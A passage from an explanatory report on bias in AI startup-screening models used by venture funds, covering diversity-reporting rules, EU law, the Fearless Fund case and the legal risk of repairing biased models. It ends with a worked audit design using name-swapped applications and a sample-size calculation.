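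Even complete reports would reveal little about bias, because the survey leaves out everyone the fund refused. If women lead 10% of the companies a fund backs, a reader can't tell whether they led 10% of the applicants or 30%. The headline figure also counts a very broad range of teams as diverse. Two White men qualify if both answer the survey and one is a veteran, though funds must also report each category separately.

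Missing answers distort the figure in the other direction. A team counts as diverse only if more than half its founders respond. If eight of a fund's 20 companies have diverse teams but the founders of four of those eight ignore the survey, the fund reports 20% instead of 40%.

A separate CFPB rule, with a compliance date of January 1, 2028, will require lenders to record information about the small businesses that apply for credit. This data will be more useful because it makes it possible to compare successful applicants with the rest. No similar requirement is planned for equity investors, even in California.

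### European law

The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties to listed high-risk uses, which include recruitment and judging whether individuals are creditworthy, but not choosing companies to invest in. Those duties therefore don't apply to a fund that scores startups, unless it also uses the system for a listed purpose, such as hiring staff for the companies it owns.

European data protection law may matter more to founders. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and it can entitle that person to information about the logic involved. A founder counts as a person even if her company is the applicant, but it is unclear whether losing the chance of a meeting is a significant enough effect. A 2010 EU directive forbids sex discrimination in setting up or extending a business, but it is also unclear whether that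 binds an investor who declines to buy shares.

### Why a repair may be illegal

In the best-known recent case about race and venture capital, the American Alliance for Equal Rights, a group that opposes racial preferences, sued the Fearless Fund in 2023 under Section 1981. The fund, based in Atlanta, ran a contest that gave $20,000 grants to businesses owned by Black women. In June 2024 a federal appeals court ruled by two votes to one that the contest probably broke the law, and ordered the fund to suspend it. The fund ended the contest in a settlement that September, so the case never reached a final judgment.

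The case was about grants, not investments, and the ruling binds federal courts in only three states. But its reasoning could apply to a fund that adds points to Black founders' scores, as Fundr does for underrepresented founders, or sets a lower cut-off for them. Section 1981 also protects White founders, and the fund's model would explicitly use race. The fund could reply that it was only correcting a measured bias, but the appeals court would not excuse a programme that excluded everyone except Black women. Section 1981 does not forbid a bonus for women, although state law may.

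Some ways of correcting a biased model are safer than others. A fund can delete a feature that only reflects past favouritism and still apply the same formula to everyone. It can also use ethnicity to train a model but not to score new founders, so that no one's own ethnicity affects their score. Kleinberg and colleagues go further and argue that a model sometimes needs an applicant's race as an input to correct biased information. If teachers write weaker recommendations for Black students, a model can learn to discount those letters only if its data show which applicants are Black. They add that much of discrimination law tries to prevent this use of race.

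Lenders face the same conflict. The Mortgage Bankers Association objects that New Jersey's disparate-impact rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). NCLC reports that the CFPB's new rule also makes it practically impossible for profit-making lenders to offer special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

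Timing may matter as well. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven, Connecticut, had broken employment law by throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have been illegal. The ruling applies to employers, but it suggests that a fund runs less legal risk if it compares several models before using any of them than if it discards a shortlist after seeing who is on it.

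### An audit a fund could run

Auditing a model carries less legal risk than repairing it, because an audit measures differences between groups without changing anyone's result. Suppose a fund receives 1,000 applications a week and its model shortlists 50. The fund should start the audit by saving the exact model, its inputs, its label and the cut-off, with a note of who chose the label and why.

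Next, the fund takes 1,000 past applications that came close to the cut-off and makes two copies of each, one with a woman's name and pronouns and one with a man's. It ranks each copy against the same competing applications. Suppose both copies get the same result in 958 pairs, only the man's copy makes the shortlist in 30, and only the woman's does in 12. If gender made no difference, the 42 split pairs should divide about evenly. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the fund has found a bias. It should repeat the test with names that suggest different ethnicities. If it uses a language model, it should also run identical copies twice to see how often the result changes by chance.

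Changing names won't reveal proxies. To look for them, the fund can neutralise one feature at a time, for example by giving every founder the same university, and see who enters or leaves the shortlist. It can also run Ceccon and colleagues' test for proxies on applicants who have volunteered their gender.

The fund then needs to know whether the model misses good companies led by women. It can ask outside reviewers to grade a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, without seeing the names or the scores. Among the companies the reviewers rate highly, the fund compares the shares of men's and women's companies that the model shortlisted. This takes a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about:

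n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the model shortlists 10% of the men's companies and 5% of the women's, reliably detecting the difference takes about 430 companies from each group. Cedar tested only 40 women. To reach that number, a smaller fund might have to combine several years of applications or pool its data with other funds.

If the fund trained its model on funding decisions, it should also train a version on revenue or survival and look closely at the companies whose rankings change most between the two versions. Someone who doesn't depend on the fund for work should check the results before the fund publishes them, and the fund should repeat the audit after any change to the system.

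A model can pass the name test and still be unfair. The model that used the founders' club credential would have passed because it never received anyone's name or gender, yet its shortlist favoured men. The outside reviewers may share investors' stereotypes, and their grades would then hide the companies the model unfairly missed. A result with no significant difference does not prove there is none, particularly in a small sample.

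Partners can still favour men when they choose from the shortlist, and the audit would not detect it. The audit also covers only companies that the model scored. If a fund finds most of its candidates through its partners' friends, many women will be missing before the model scores anyone.
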